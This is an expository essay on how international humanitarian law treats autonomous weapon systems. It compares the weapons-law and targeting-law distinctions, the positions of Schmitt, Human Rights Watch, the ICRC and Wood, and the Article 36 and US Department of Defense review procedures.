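# Means and methods of warfare in the legal debate on autonomous weapons

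## Two distinctions: weapon and use, means and method

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It limits which weapons they may use and which people and things they may attack, and it applies equally to both sides, regardless of who started the war. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States has not joined it, but many of its rules are also customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and binds them without a treaty.

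An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Since 2013 governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued over whether such weapons are compatible with IHL, chiefly at United Nations talks in Geneva. Much of the argument depends on two older distinctions. Lawyers distinguish between whether a weapon is unlawful in itself and whether a particular use of it is unlawful. They also distinguish between means of warfare, which are weapons, and methods of warfare, which are ways of fighting. These are separate distinctions, although "use" and "method" sound similar.

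### The weapon and the attack

A weapon can be unlawful in itself, or a lawful weapon can be used unlawfully. Schmitt (2013) illustrates the distinction with a rifle and a biological weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a reply to Human Rights Watch, which had called for a ban on autonomous weapons the year before. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who shoots a civilian with it uses it unlawfully. A biological weapon is unlawful even against enemy soldiers, whom the other side is otherwise free to attack.

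Each of these two cases has its own body of rules. Weapons law determines whether a weapon is lawful in itself. A weapon that fails these rules is unlawful per se, and no commander may use it anywhere. Targeting law governs the conduct of attacks through the rules of distinction (attack only combatants and military objectives), proportionality (do not cause excessive civilian harm) and precautions (take the practicable steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm). An attack that breaks targeting law is unlawful, but the weapon stays lawful and other units may go on using it.

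The two judgements also rest on different facts. A weapon's lawfulness depends on its design and intended use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its online casebook on IHL that an attack's lawfulness depends on what the attacker aimed at and could foresee, not on who died.

Schmitt's example of a weapon that people often misjudge is the SCUD, an inaccurate missile that Iraq fired during the Gulf War of 1990–91. The missile was not unlawful in itself, because Iraq could lawfully have used it against troops in open desert, and some SCUDs did strike very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians. But Iraq also repeatedly fired SCUDs towards cities. Those attacks were unlawful even though the cities contained military objectives, because the missile was too inaccurate to hit those objectives reliably.

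The distinction between weapon and use is less clear than these examples suggest. Some treaties on particular weapons leave the weapon lawful but restrict how armed forces may use it. For example, under a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a state may keep incendiary weapons but may not drop them from aircraft on a military objective inside a concentration of civilians. Such a rule applies to a named weapon, as weapons law does, but a commander can comply with it or break it only in a particular attack.

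### Means and methods

The law regulates both means and methods of warfare. Schmitt defines means as weapons and weapon systems, and methods as the tactics, techniques and procedures by which armed forces conduct hostilities. A weapon system, such as a Predator drone with its Hellfire missile, includes the weapon and the items that go with it. Under these definitions, an autonomous weapon system is a means, and using several of them to besiege a populated area by targeting all vehicles that enter or leave it is a method.

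The ICRC casebook gives "method" two senses. In the narrower sense, a method is the way someone uses a weapon. In the wider sense, it is any tactical or strategic procedure for weakening the adversary, whether or not it involves a particular weapon. Bombing is a method in this wider sense, and so is bombing from high altitude. The ICRC concedes that the exact scope of the term remains unclear and that lawyers have no agreed list of prohibited methods. Some include reprisals and the use of human shields, while others treat these as separate prohibitions.

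A few methods are unlawful in themselves, just as some weapons are. Article 54(1) of Additional Protocol I prohibits starving civilians as a method of warfare. Article 40 prohibits denial of quarter, which means ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening the enemy with such an order, or fighting on that basis. An officer who gives such an order breaks the law whatever weapons the troops carry. Article 37 prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing enemies by deceiving them into believing that the law entitles them to protection or obliges them to give it, for example by pretending to surrender. Camouflage and decoys remain lawful because they mislead the enemy without abusing trust in the law's protection.

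The two distinctions cross, and each combination has its own examples:

| | Unlawful in itself | Lawful in itself, unlawful in a particular use |
|---|---|---|
| **Means** (weapons) | A biological weapon, even against soldiers | A rifle fired at a civilian |
| **Method** (ways of fighting) | Starvation of civilians; denial of quarter | Aerial bombardment that treats several separate military targets in a town as one |

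A method is a general practice, while a use is one attack on one day against one target. High-altitude bombing, for example, is a method that a staff officer can write into a manual and a lawyer can assess before anyone has carried it out. Schmitt offers his siege example only to illustrate what a method is, but it also shows how a method differs from a use, because whether the siege would be lawful depends on who uses the road. A force that struck every vehicle would be attacking civilians if civilians drove there, but it might break no rule if only military vehicles used the road.

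### What Additional Protocol I requires

The ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* begins its rules on fighting with the principle that the parties' right to choose methods or means of warfare is not unlimited. Article 35(2) prohibits weapons and methods "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Schmitt takes this to mean suffering that serves no military purpose. The rule protects combatants, since attackers may not target civilians at all.

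Under the basic rule of distinction in Article 48, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 52(2) defines an object as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets this test by its nature, while a house meets it only while soldiers use it or intend to.

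Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and defines them as attacks of any of these kinds:

- attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective;
- attacks with a method or means that nobody can direct at a specific military objective;
- attacks with a method or means whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires.

In each case, the attack must also be of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction to count as indiscriminate. Under the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b), an attack also counts as indiscriminate if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

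Article 57 turns these prohibitions into duties of care for the people who plan an attack or decide on it. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods of attack to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm will be excessive, the attack must stop. They must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances prevent it, and where several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. In Schmitt's view, customary law contains the same rules on distinction, proportionality, precautions and unnecessary suffering, so they bind the United States too.

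The terms "means" and "methods" appear together in the heading of the treaty's Part III and in Articles 35, 36 (on the review of new weapons), 51(4), 55 (on the natural environment) and 57(2)(a)(ii). Some of these provisions belong to weapons law and others to targeting law. Article 35(2) rules out a weapon or method because of its nature, while Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires a commander choosing among several lawful weapons and tactics to take civilians into account. The words "means" and "method" therefore do not show whether a rule belongs to weapons law or targeting law.

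Article 51(4) fits the scheme least well. Schmitt treats the clauses on weapons that cannot be directed, or whose effects cannot be controlled, as the treaty version of the customary ban on indiscriminate weapons. He treats the clause on undirected attacks as a targeting rule for cases in which the attacker could have aimed the weapon at a lawful target but did not. But all of these clauses define types of attack, and they appear in the section on protecting civilians, not the one on methods and means. Read literally, they could cover a SCUD fired at a city as an attack with a means that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, although the SCUD is not an unlawful weapon. The ICRC casebook accepts that the prohibition of indiscriminate effects can concern either the nature of a weapon or its use. The same words can therefore support a finding against a weapon or against a single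 attack.

### Autonomous weapon systems

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapon systems, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, but the main working definitions hardly differ. The 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense, which Schmitt quotes, covers systems that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". The ICRC's 2025 position paper, also titled *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, uses much the same test and describes how such systems work. After a person activates the system, its sensors measure Signals such as heat, shape, movement or radar emissions, and it applies force when the readings match a target profile, the general pattern of a type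 of target. A profile might be the infrared signature of a kind of military vehicle, so the user does not choose the individual vehicle that the weapon will strike.

Armed forces already use weapons that meet this definition. Close-in weapon systems are guns or short-range missiles on warships that detect incoming missiles and shoot them down. The crew of the American Phalanx gun, for example, can program it to recognise missiles by speed and altitude. Active protection systems defend armoured vehicles in a similar way. Some loitering munitions also qualify. These are flying weapons that circle over an area until their sensors find a matching target, then dive onto it. The ICRC also counts mines, which means the definition does not require artificial intelligence.

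Earlier writers drew the line between automatic and autonomous differently. In 2013 Schmitt described Phalanx as an automatic defence, but classed air and missile defences such as Aegis, Patriot and Iron Dome as autonomous systems under human supervision. Under either account, a "fire and forget" missile is not autonomous if the pilot has picked the target and the missile only locks onto it.

An autonomous weapon is therefore a means of warfare, but it is hard to apply weapons law to the machine and targeting law to the person who activates it, because after launch the machine performs a step that targeting law expects of the attacker. A rifle plays no part in choosing the target. The soldier looks, concludes that the figure ahead is an enemy combatant, and fires, so a lawyer can assess the rifle and the soldier's decision separately. The person who activates an autonomous weapon approves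 a target profile, an area and a period of time but, as Boulanin and colleagues note, may not know the exact target, place or moment of the strike. The decision to use force comes earlier than with other weapons and rests on assumptions about what will be there when the sensors find a match.

Suppose a loitering munition destroys a civilian lorry because the lorry's outline matched the profile of an armoured vehicle. One lawyer could call this a defect of the weapon, because its sensors and software cannot tell the two vehicles apart and so nobody can direct it at a specific military objective. Another could call it an unlawful attack, because the commander released the munition over a road that civilians use. If the force sends such munitions over the same district every night to strike whatever matches the profile, a third could call the practice an unlawful method. All three arguments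 would rest on how the software classified vehicles on that road.

Lawyers disagree on whether an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it or when a target triggers it, and on whether one activation that leads to several strikes is one attack or several. The ICRC regards each engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins at activation, because people must make the legal assessment and can do so only before the machine takes over. On this view, a commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period of its operation.

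These disputes stem from a disagreement about what IHL requires of people. Ulgen, in *Technological Innovations and the Changing Character of Warfare*, reads Articles 48, 51(5)(b) and 57 as duties of human judgement. Ulgen grants that Article 48 is addressed to "the Parties to the conflict", which might imply that a state could fulfil it with advanced target-recognition systems. But Ulgen considers this hard to maintain where civilians and fighters mix. The ICRC likewise accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks but insists that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. Boulanin and colleagues describe a rival reading, on which IHL regulates only effects and armed forces may combine humans and machines as they like so long as the results are lawful.

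Whether target selection is part of the weapon or part of its use depends on the choice between these readings. If only effects count, it is a technical property of the weapon, like a missile's accuracy, and engineers can measure it on a test range. If the law requires human judgement, a commander who leaves the selection to the machine may break targeting law even when the machine selects correctly.

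## Testing whether an autonomous weapon is unlawful in itself

In November 2012 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, the first major report by campaigners on autonomous weapons. They concluded that "fully autonomous" weapons, which would select and fire on targets without meaningful human involvement, could not meet the standards of IHL and that governments should ban them.

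Human Rights Watch relied mainly on distinction. It argued that a machine could not tell soldiers from civilians, especially where fighters wear no uniform and hide their weapons, because people make that judgement partly by reading one another's intentions. It also argued that no programmer could reproduce the human judgement that proportionality requires. Apart from the law, it feared that robots would lack the compassion that sometimes stops soldiers from killing civilians, and that a dictator could therefore use them without worrying that they would hold back.

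Schmitt replied in February 2013 that if the weapons could not meet these standards, customary law would already prohibit them, even without a new ban. He mainly argued that Human Rights Watch had confused weapons law with targeting law. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on who is nearby and how much the target matters at the time. If robots often misjudged this, the resulting attacks would be unlawful, but that would not make the robots unlawful weapons, just as Iraq's attacks on cities did not make the SCUD missile an unlawful weapon.

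The charge is more convincing for proportionality than for distinction, because weapons law has its own version of distinction, the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A machine that could never tell a soldier from a civilian might seem an obvious example of such a weapon, so Schmitt had to show that the ban is narrow.

### Suffering, aim and effects

He found the ban on unnecessary suffering the easiest rule to apply. It concerns what a weapon does to the person it hits, and a bullet causes the same wound whether a soldier or a computer selected the target. An autonomous aircraft would be unlawful if, for example, it carried bombs whose fragments surgeons could not easily find in a wound, but the reason would be the bombs rather than the aircraft's autonomy.

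The next test is whether anyone can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. Schmitt listed what sensors could already do in 2013: measure an object's shape, size and speed, identify its engine type and material, intercept its communications, and watch it until it was relatively isolated. But he argued that even a system that cannot tell civilians from combatants can be lawful in itself, because not every battlefield contains civilians. A force could send it against a tank formation in remote desert, or use it from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes. Using the same system on a road that carries both military and civilian traffic would be unlawful.

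A weapon that hits its target accurately can still fail the third test, which concerns effects that nobody can control. The standard example is an infection that spreads from soldiers to civilians. Schmitt added the example of an autonomous system that searches for computer networks shared by the military and civilians and attacks them with malware likely to spread into the civilian part.

As Schmitt summed up the law, an autonomous weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if, "given its intended use", there are no circumstances in which a force can use it discriminately. Few weapons would fail this test. His example of one that would is an anti-personnel system designed for cities that cannot distinguish fighters from civilians. Soldiers and civilians regularly mix in cities, so the system needs sensors and software good enough to tell them apart. Schmitt added that systems that can operate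 only where there are no civilians must have something that keeps them there, such as a short range, programmed boundaries or a time limit.

Under a literal reading of the rule, even the urban weapon would be lawful in itself, because a force could use it lawfully in a district that every civilian had left. Schmitt still considers it unlawful, so he must take "intended use" to mean the ordinary conditions for which the weapon was built, not exceptional ones. He does not say how often the urban system may be wrong before it becomes unlawful. Elsewhere he writes that IHL requires only reasonableness, not perfection, from both people and machines.

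Schmitt also accused Human Rights Watch of asking more of machines than of people. Enemies have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries, and the fact that this sometimes works does not make a rifle indiscriminate. Pilots routinely fire at aircraft they cannot see. Close human observation can fail too. In 1994 American F-15 pilots flew past and looked at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. These cases show that people make terrible mistakes, but they are weaker evidence for autonomous weapons, because the computers on the *Vincennes* only had to report an aircraft's altitude, not decide what it was and whether to fire.

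Another legal argument rests on the Martens Clause, which Additional Protocol I repeats from older treaties. The clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Schmitt regards it as a failsafe for gaps in the law, and thinks that treaties and custom now leave very few. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) argues that existing law does not specifically address the issues these weapons raise, so the clause applies and weighs in favour of a ban. The two sides disagree about what counts as a gap, since general rules on weapons cover autonomous ones but no treaty deals with handing target selection over to a machine.

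### The duty to choose the least harmful weapon

Schmitt thought the key to the controversy was the duty in targeting law to choose the means of attack that endangers civilians least. A commander must use a human-controlled weapon instead of an autonomous one if it would do the job equally well, with less harm to civilians and no significant risk to its operator. If autonomous weapons perform as poorly as their critics expect, this duty will keep them out of most attacks where civilians are present.

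Schmitt then used the same duty to argue against the ban. An autonomous weapon might carry non-lethal arms that crewed systems lack, have better sensors, or make better decisions in places too dangerous for people. If it would kill two civilians in an attack and a crewed aircraft would kill six, a commander who has both must use the autonomous weapon, even though six deaths would not be excessive in that attack. If a treaty has banned the weapon, the commander may lawfully send the aircraft, and four more civilians die. Schmitt added that IHL also protects combatants, so it would be odd to outlaw a weapon that spares soldiers without increasing the danger to civilians.

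The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on whether autonomous weapons would be less harmful. Schmitt admitted that in 2013 no one could say whether they would be, only that no one could rule it out. The argument also assumes that the attack will take place with or without autonomous weapons. If cheap autonomous weapons lead armed forces to launch attacks that they would otherwise have forgone, the extra deaths have to be weighed against any reduction in harm.

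Human Rights Watch replied in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) that users would probably disregard the duty in some circumstances. Schmitt can hardly deny this, since he called the unlawful use of lawful weapons "far from rare". He also conceded that what the duty requires depends on which alternatives are feasible at the time.

### Two standards applied to one munition

In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC sets a stricter standard. Under this standard, an autonomous weapon is banned as indiscriminate unless it can be used lawfully "in all of the normal or expected circumstances". Lawful use must therefore be possible across the weapon's whole intended purpose, whereas Schmitt requires only some lawful use within that purpose.

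A loitering munition might recognise tanks by their outline and engine noise but often mistake tractors and excavators for them. If an army buys it only for empty desert and its range is too short for it to leave, it passes both tests. If the army buys it for a war that will cross both desert and farmland, it still passes Schmitt's rule, because the desert is part of its intended use, though a commander who launches it over farms at harvest time breaks targeting law. Because the army also expects to use it over farmland, it fails the ICRC's standard unless commanders can take precautions that make up for its poor recognition.

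The standards therefore give different answers mainly for weapons with a mixed purpose. They agree on Schmitt's urban system, and he comes close to the ICRC's language in a footnote that quotes the drafters of Article 36 of Additional Protocol I on a weapon's "normal or expected use". Neither he nor the ICRC cites a treaty or a judgment for the decisive words "no circumstances" and "all". The ICRC's version has a practical advantage because it gives states a reason to set limits on a weapon's use when they buy it. An army that restricted the munition to desert would keep it from being unlawful in itself. But a strict reading could rule out many weapons. A very large bomb, for example, is hard to use lawfully in a crowded city, yet lawyers do not usually call it indiscriminate by nature just because its owner expects to fight in cities as well as in the open.

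### Opaque, learning and swarming systems

The ICRC breaks an autonomous weapon's performance down into steps: whether the target profile fits only military objectives, whether the sensors detect that profile accurately, whether the software triggers the strike reliably, and whether the munition hits what the software selected. One of the ICRC's most far-reaching findings is that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its design prevents the user from understanding, predicting or explaining the result. In the ICRC's view, such a user is in effect firing without knowing what the weapon will hit.

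This would rule out "black box" systems, whose inner workings the user, and perhaps the lawyer who reviewed the weapon, cannot understand. The ICRC worries even more about machine-learning systems that keep changing after an attack begins. It also doubts whether a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm, a group of machines whose interactions can produce behaviour that nobody designed. Predictions about a swarm would be probabilities that hold only for the conditions its makers anticipated. The ICRC concludes that such weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

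Schmitt's rule would not lead to this result. An opaque swarm that attacks warships in an empty stretch of sea endangers no civilians, even if its users do not understand how it works. The wording of Article 51(4) gives him some support, because its further condition, that the attack be of a nature to strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, is hard to meet where there are no civilians. But the swarm must then stay in its area, which raises the ICRC's concern again, because users cannot rely on self-modifying software to stay within a programmed boundary. The software cannot change a physical limit, such as a fuel supply that runs out after twenty kilometres.

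In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026), a researcher in military ethics, defends a position close to Schmitt's. Wood answers the point about predictability by asking whether a system is "predictable enough for a particular mission". The less predictable it is, the fewer missions commanders may give it. Wood compares its errors with the drift of a guided missile or an artillery shell after launch, which does not make those weapons unlawful.

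The comparison is only partly convincing. Shells land in a cluster around the point where the gunners aimed, and testers can measure the spread. When recognition software makes an error, the weapon may strike anywhere in the search area, hitting whatever resembles the target. Tests predict such errors well only if the battlefield resembles the test site.

### A bomb and a drone

Schmitt accepts that some autonomous weapons would be indiscriminate by nature. Wood instead holds that distinction is at its core a rule about how weapons are used, and that even very primitive autonomous systems are not unlawful merely because of their limitations. A bomb cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, and the duty to do so falls on the people who drop it.

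The argument rests largely on a hypothetical case. An enemy command centre in a city holds military staff and between five and ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. A few dozen people work in the office building next door. The target is important enough that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a precision bomb or send in a small armed drone. The bomb will kill everyone inside and may injure people next door. The drone identifies combat dress very reliably and weapons less reliably. It will kill every soldier and three to five civilians, because it will mistake some mops for rifles and some telephone receivers for pistols.

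Wood concludes that the attacker must use the drone, since it will kill fewer people. One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaners incidentally, while the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood replies that a drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone. It carries out a process that the commander started, and with either weapon the commander directed that process at the command centre. If the drone breaches distinction because it cannot tell the cleaners from the soldiers, then the bomb breaches it for the same reason.

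This is the hardest case for anyone who wants to condemn autonomous weapons as such, but it depends on treating the building as the target. The drone leaves the building standing and shoots people one at a time. If each engagement is a separate attack, as the ICRC holds, the commander has knowingly launched several attacks that will strike civilians through mistaken identity. The case also gives the commander too few options. The law requires all feasible precautions, so a commander would have to consider attacking at night, when the cleaners may have gone home, or sending soldiers.

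Schmitt's urban weapon and Wood's drone are the same kind of machine. By Schmitt's test, the drone's lawfulness depends on whether it recognizes weapons well enough for use in a city. Wood would assess this again before each mission, whereas Schmitt would first assess the design and, if its recognition were poor enough, rule the weapon out for all missions.

Schmitt's desert example depends on the absence of civilians, but wounded or surrendering soldiers complicate even that case. A tank crew, for example, may climb out with raised hands. The ICRC warns that using an anti-personnel system that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness may, depending on how it is used, amount to denial of quarter, particularly if a force deploys such systems in swarms. It adds that states disagree on the signs of surrender. France and Belgium take a white flag to mean surrender, while the United States and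 Canada take it to mean a wish to negotiate.

Wood answers that the law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, and that machines can already recognise raised hands and discarded weapons. For the wounded, the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, and a pilot strafing a trench sees less than the infantry inside it. This argument is stronger for a missile fired from far away than for a drone hovering a few metres above the trench with a camera.

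### From intended use to actual use

In its later replies to Schmitt, Human Rights Watch mostly set aside the per se test and argued about how armies use a weapon once they have it. In 2014 it accepted that one can almost always imagine a lawful use for a widely condemned weapon. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, used to give the example of an isolated military target in an unpopulated desert. Yet Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2016 that armed forces had used them widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. It expects armed forces to use autonomous weapons in populated areas too.

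This is a serious answer to Schmitt's policy argument, but it tends to confirm his legal one. States adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008 because general IHL had not settled whether those weapons were lawful, and a weapon that needs a treaty to make it unlawful was not clearly unlawful before.

Human Rights Watch's language moved in the same direction. The organisation originally based its proposed ban on existing IHL and wanted a treaty to codify it, as a writer on the American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy noted in 2013. In its 2012 report, it called the weapons unable to meet legal standards. By 2016 it wrote that they would "likely be unable to comply reliably", and in 2020 it wrote of "significant hurdles to compliance" and presented a new treaty as the remedy (Human Rights Watch, 2020). It has since also argued that killing by such systems would be arbitrary under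 human rights law because they cannot judge whether force is a last resort. Wood nevertheless complains that critics took care to separate systems from their uses for a time after Schmitt's reply, then began to conflate them again.

Current military practice offers evidence for both sides. The ICRC reports that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Schmitt relied on limits of this kind. But armies have laid mines, which also fit the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons, with far less restraint and terrible results for civilians. The difference may lie partly in cost and supervision, since mines, unlike a warship's defensive guns, have no trained crew beside them.

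### Which premises of 2013 have aged

Schmitt called a ban on autonomous weapons premature because none had "even left the drawing board". He meant systems with no human supervisor, though his wording was awkward because the same article classed supervised missile defences such as Aegis as autonomous. Human Rights Watch likewise wrote in 2014 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. In 2025 the ICRC described the use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict as "already a reality", and Wood points to a variety of increasingly autonomous systems in the war in Ukraine. Weapons that operate without any supervision remain the exception.

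In 2013 the United States also had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons beyond supervised systems for defending bases and vehicles. Schmitt did not expect this to last. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), a longer article that grew out of the reply, gave military reasons for removing the human operator. Remotely piloted aircraft need large crews (at least 55 people for a Predator, by one estimate), an enemy can jam the link to the operator, and future combat may move too fast for people to follow. The ICRC now lists offensive loitering munitions, swarms and a wider range of targets among current military trends, which on this point match Schmitt's forecast better than the official plans.

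Schmitt's assumptions about the software are also out of date. He expected weapons to attack only targets that met predetermined criteria, with operators setting the thresholds. Human Rights Watch made a similar assumption when it argued that machines could not cope with unforeseen behaviour because people must program them in advance. Machine learning undermines both positions. Software that learns from examples can recognise things for which nobody wrote a rule, which weakens the claim that machines can never distinguish. It can also fail in ways nobody programmed, and the only remedy in Schmitt's reply is to confine the weapon to places without civilians.

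This weakens his case for waiting but does not change his per se rule, which would apply to a weapon in development or in use. Now that autonomous weapons are in service, states can test how well particular systems recognise their targets and where they fail, so they no longer have to rely on speculation to argue about the whole category.

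## Reviewing the weapon before it is fielded and judging its use

Lawyers for the government that wants a weapon are usually the first to apply these tests to it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges every state party to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon. A state that designs its own loitering munition therefore has to start the review while engineers can still change the design, and a state that buys one abroad has to do its own review. Two states can reach different conclusions about the same munition because each applies the treaties it has joined. If the munition scatters bomblets, a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions may have to reject it, while a state outside that treaty may be free to buy it.

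The words "some or all" allow for two adverse findings. If the law would prohibit the weapon in all circumstances, the state must not use it. If the law would prohibit it only in some, the state may field it but must not use it in those circumstances.

A state reviewing a weapon has to judge only its "normal or expected use" and need not foresee all possible misuse. The committee that presented the article to the diplomatic conference explained this in its report, which Schmitt quotes. The committee thereby ruled out a literal reading of the phrase, under which every weapon would fail review because soldiers can misuse any weapon.

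### New weapons and new methods

Schmitt holds that customary law also obliges states outside the Protocol to review new means of warfare before using them. The point is less settled than he makes it sound. Human Rights Watch had suggested that states disagree about it, and Article 36, a British campaign group that shares the provision's name, reported in a 2016 briefing for diplomats that some participants in the Geneva talks considered the duty "arguably" customary. The ICRC calls reviews critical for every state, but its 2025 paper describes the specific obligation as one for parties to the Protocol.

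A party to Additional Protocol I must review both an autonomous weapon and the tactics its forces develop for it. Schmitt found no consensus that customary law requires a review of methods of warfare, so a non-party arguably has to review only the weapon, in light of its envisaged use. It may also, arguably, wait until shortly before using the weapon.

Suppose a state outside the Protocol reviews a loitering munition for use against armoured columns, and its army later adopts the tactic of sending dozens of them to close a road. Because the munition is no longer new, customary law may not require the state to review the tactic, even though it is the tactic that endangers civilians. Targeting law still applies to each attack, but no lawyer has to examine the whole plan beforehand. Schmitt recommends reviewing both weapon and tactics whenever feasible.

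This gap may be narrower than it looks for autonomous weapons, because new tactics are often introduced through software. Schmitt reads the law as requiring a new review after any significant modification of a weapon. An update that lets munitions search in groups changes both the weapon and the way of fighting, so a state cannot easily avoid a review by calling the update a new method.

### The reviewer's questions

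Schmitt quotes the list that the US Air Force gave its lawyers in 2011. They take the questions in this order:

1. Does a treaty or a customary rule that the United States accepts specifically prohibit or restrict the weapon?
2. If there is no express prohibition, is the weapon calculated to cause superfluous injury?
3. Can its user direct it against a specific military objective and, if not, is it of a nature to affect military objectives and civilians without distinction?

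For a loitering munition, the first two questions mostly concern the warhead. Only the third depends much on autonomy, and the lawyer needs engineers to explain what the sensors detect and how often the software is wrong before answering it.

The United States adds a second procedure for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the 2012 directive that Schmitt discussed. It requires the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding.

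Under the 2012 version, officials first checked that the design allowed "appropriate levels of human judgment", that the weapon would finish its engagements within the time its commander intended or else stop or request instructions, and that plans existed for realistic tests. Before fielding, they reviewed the test results and the training. Lawyers had to complete a preliminary legal review by the first decision and a full one by the decision to field the weapon. The 2023 version adds that a weapon must stay within the geographic area its commander intends. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the department still requires training, tactics and doctrine that let operators understand the system's limitations "in realistic operational conditions". US policy therefore includes some methods of warfare in the review, even if customary law does not require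 this.

The directive exempts many weapons from senior approval, though not from ordinary legal review. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by striking objects. They also cover non-lethal attacks on equipment, such as jamming. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets needs senior approval, but the directive does not ban it. The directive excludes mines altogether, although they meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

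A weapon's category therefore decides how much scrutiny it receives, and the line between categories is unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article on an American law and policy website, gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, which has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones may now search for the individual tanks, it is doubtful that an operator has selected the targets. A swarm that its makers submitted as semi-autonomous would then be doing what the department normally allows only after senior review.

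The procedure may already have changed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. CSIS wants the update to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would extend review to programs that never leave a headquarters. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary about the opposite risk, that a hurried revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

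### Judgements made before launch

The Air Force list omits proportionality and precautions. Schmitt defends the omission by arguing that both depend on circumstances. Nobody reviewing a bomb can know how many civilians will be near a target three years later or how important that target will be. He makes one exception, for a weapon whose use will inevitably cause a predictable amount of civilian harm, such as malware written for one particular attack. In that case, the reviewer already knows the circumstances and has to assess proportionality before the weapon is ready for use.

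This division works for a bomb because the person who drops it makes the judgement later, but with an autonomous weapon someone may already have made part of that judgement. In the same article, Schmitt describes how programmers could set a maximum level of civilian harm for a strike on a tank, after a person has decided that this level generally satisfies the proportionality rule. He adds that the limit would have to be very conservative and that operators must be able to adjust it as the war changes. Software could then raise the limit if it found a concentration of tanks, or vary it according to whether a tank was heading towards or away from the front.

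Schmitt thus puts a proportionality judgement into the weapon but leaves proportionality out of the weapon's review. The two positions are compatible if commanders do reset X before each mission. The reviewer then needs to check only that commanders can change X and understand what it means, and that the default is low. If X is fixed in the software, or if crews never change the default in practice, the reviewer may be the last lawyer to consider X. Schmitt's reason for the malware exception would then apply here too, at least in part.

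Target profiles raise the same difficulty for distinction. A reviewer can approve a profile for tanks with some confidence, because a tank is a military objective wherever it is, but a lorry's status can depend on how it is being used. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front, which is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way. Nobody can establish that use in a laboratory, so a reviewer who approves a general lorry profile is guessing how the lorries it matches will be used.

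### Conditions and repeated reviews

The ICRC calls for more demanding reviews. Reviewers, like users, must be able to understand, predict and explain what the weapon does. The ICRC expects a rigorous review to lead to restrictions on many autonomous weapons, so a review can do more than approve or reject a weapon. The state must review a system again if the way it selects or engages targets changes, for example through machine learning.

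Boulanin and colleagues reach a similar position from a broader reading of IHL. They conclude that a state must be able to reliably foresee whether a weapon's effects would break the law, control the weapon in use, and trace what it did back to the people responsible. They leave open how a reviewer should measure unpredictability, and recommend that states compare their practical standards for what users must know about a system.

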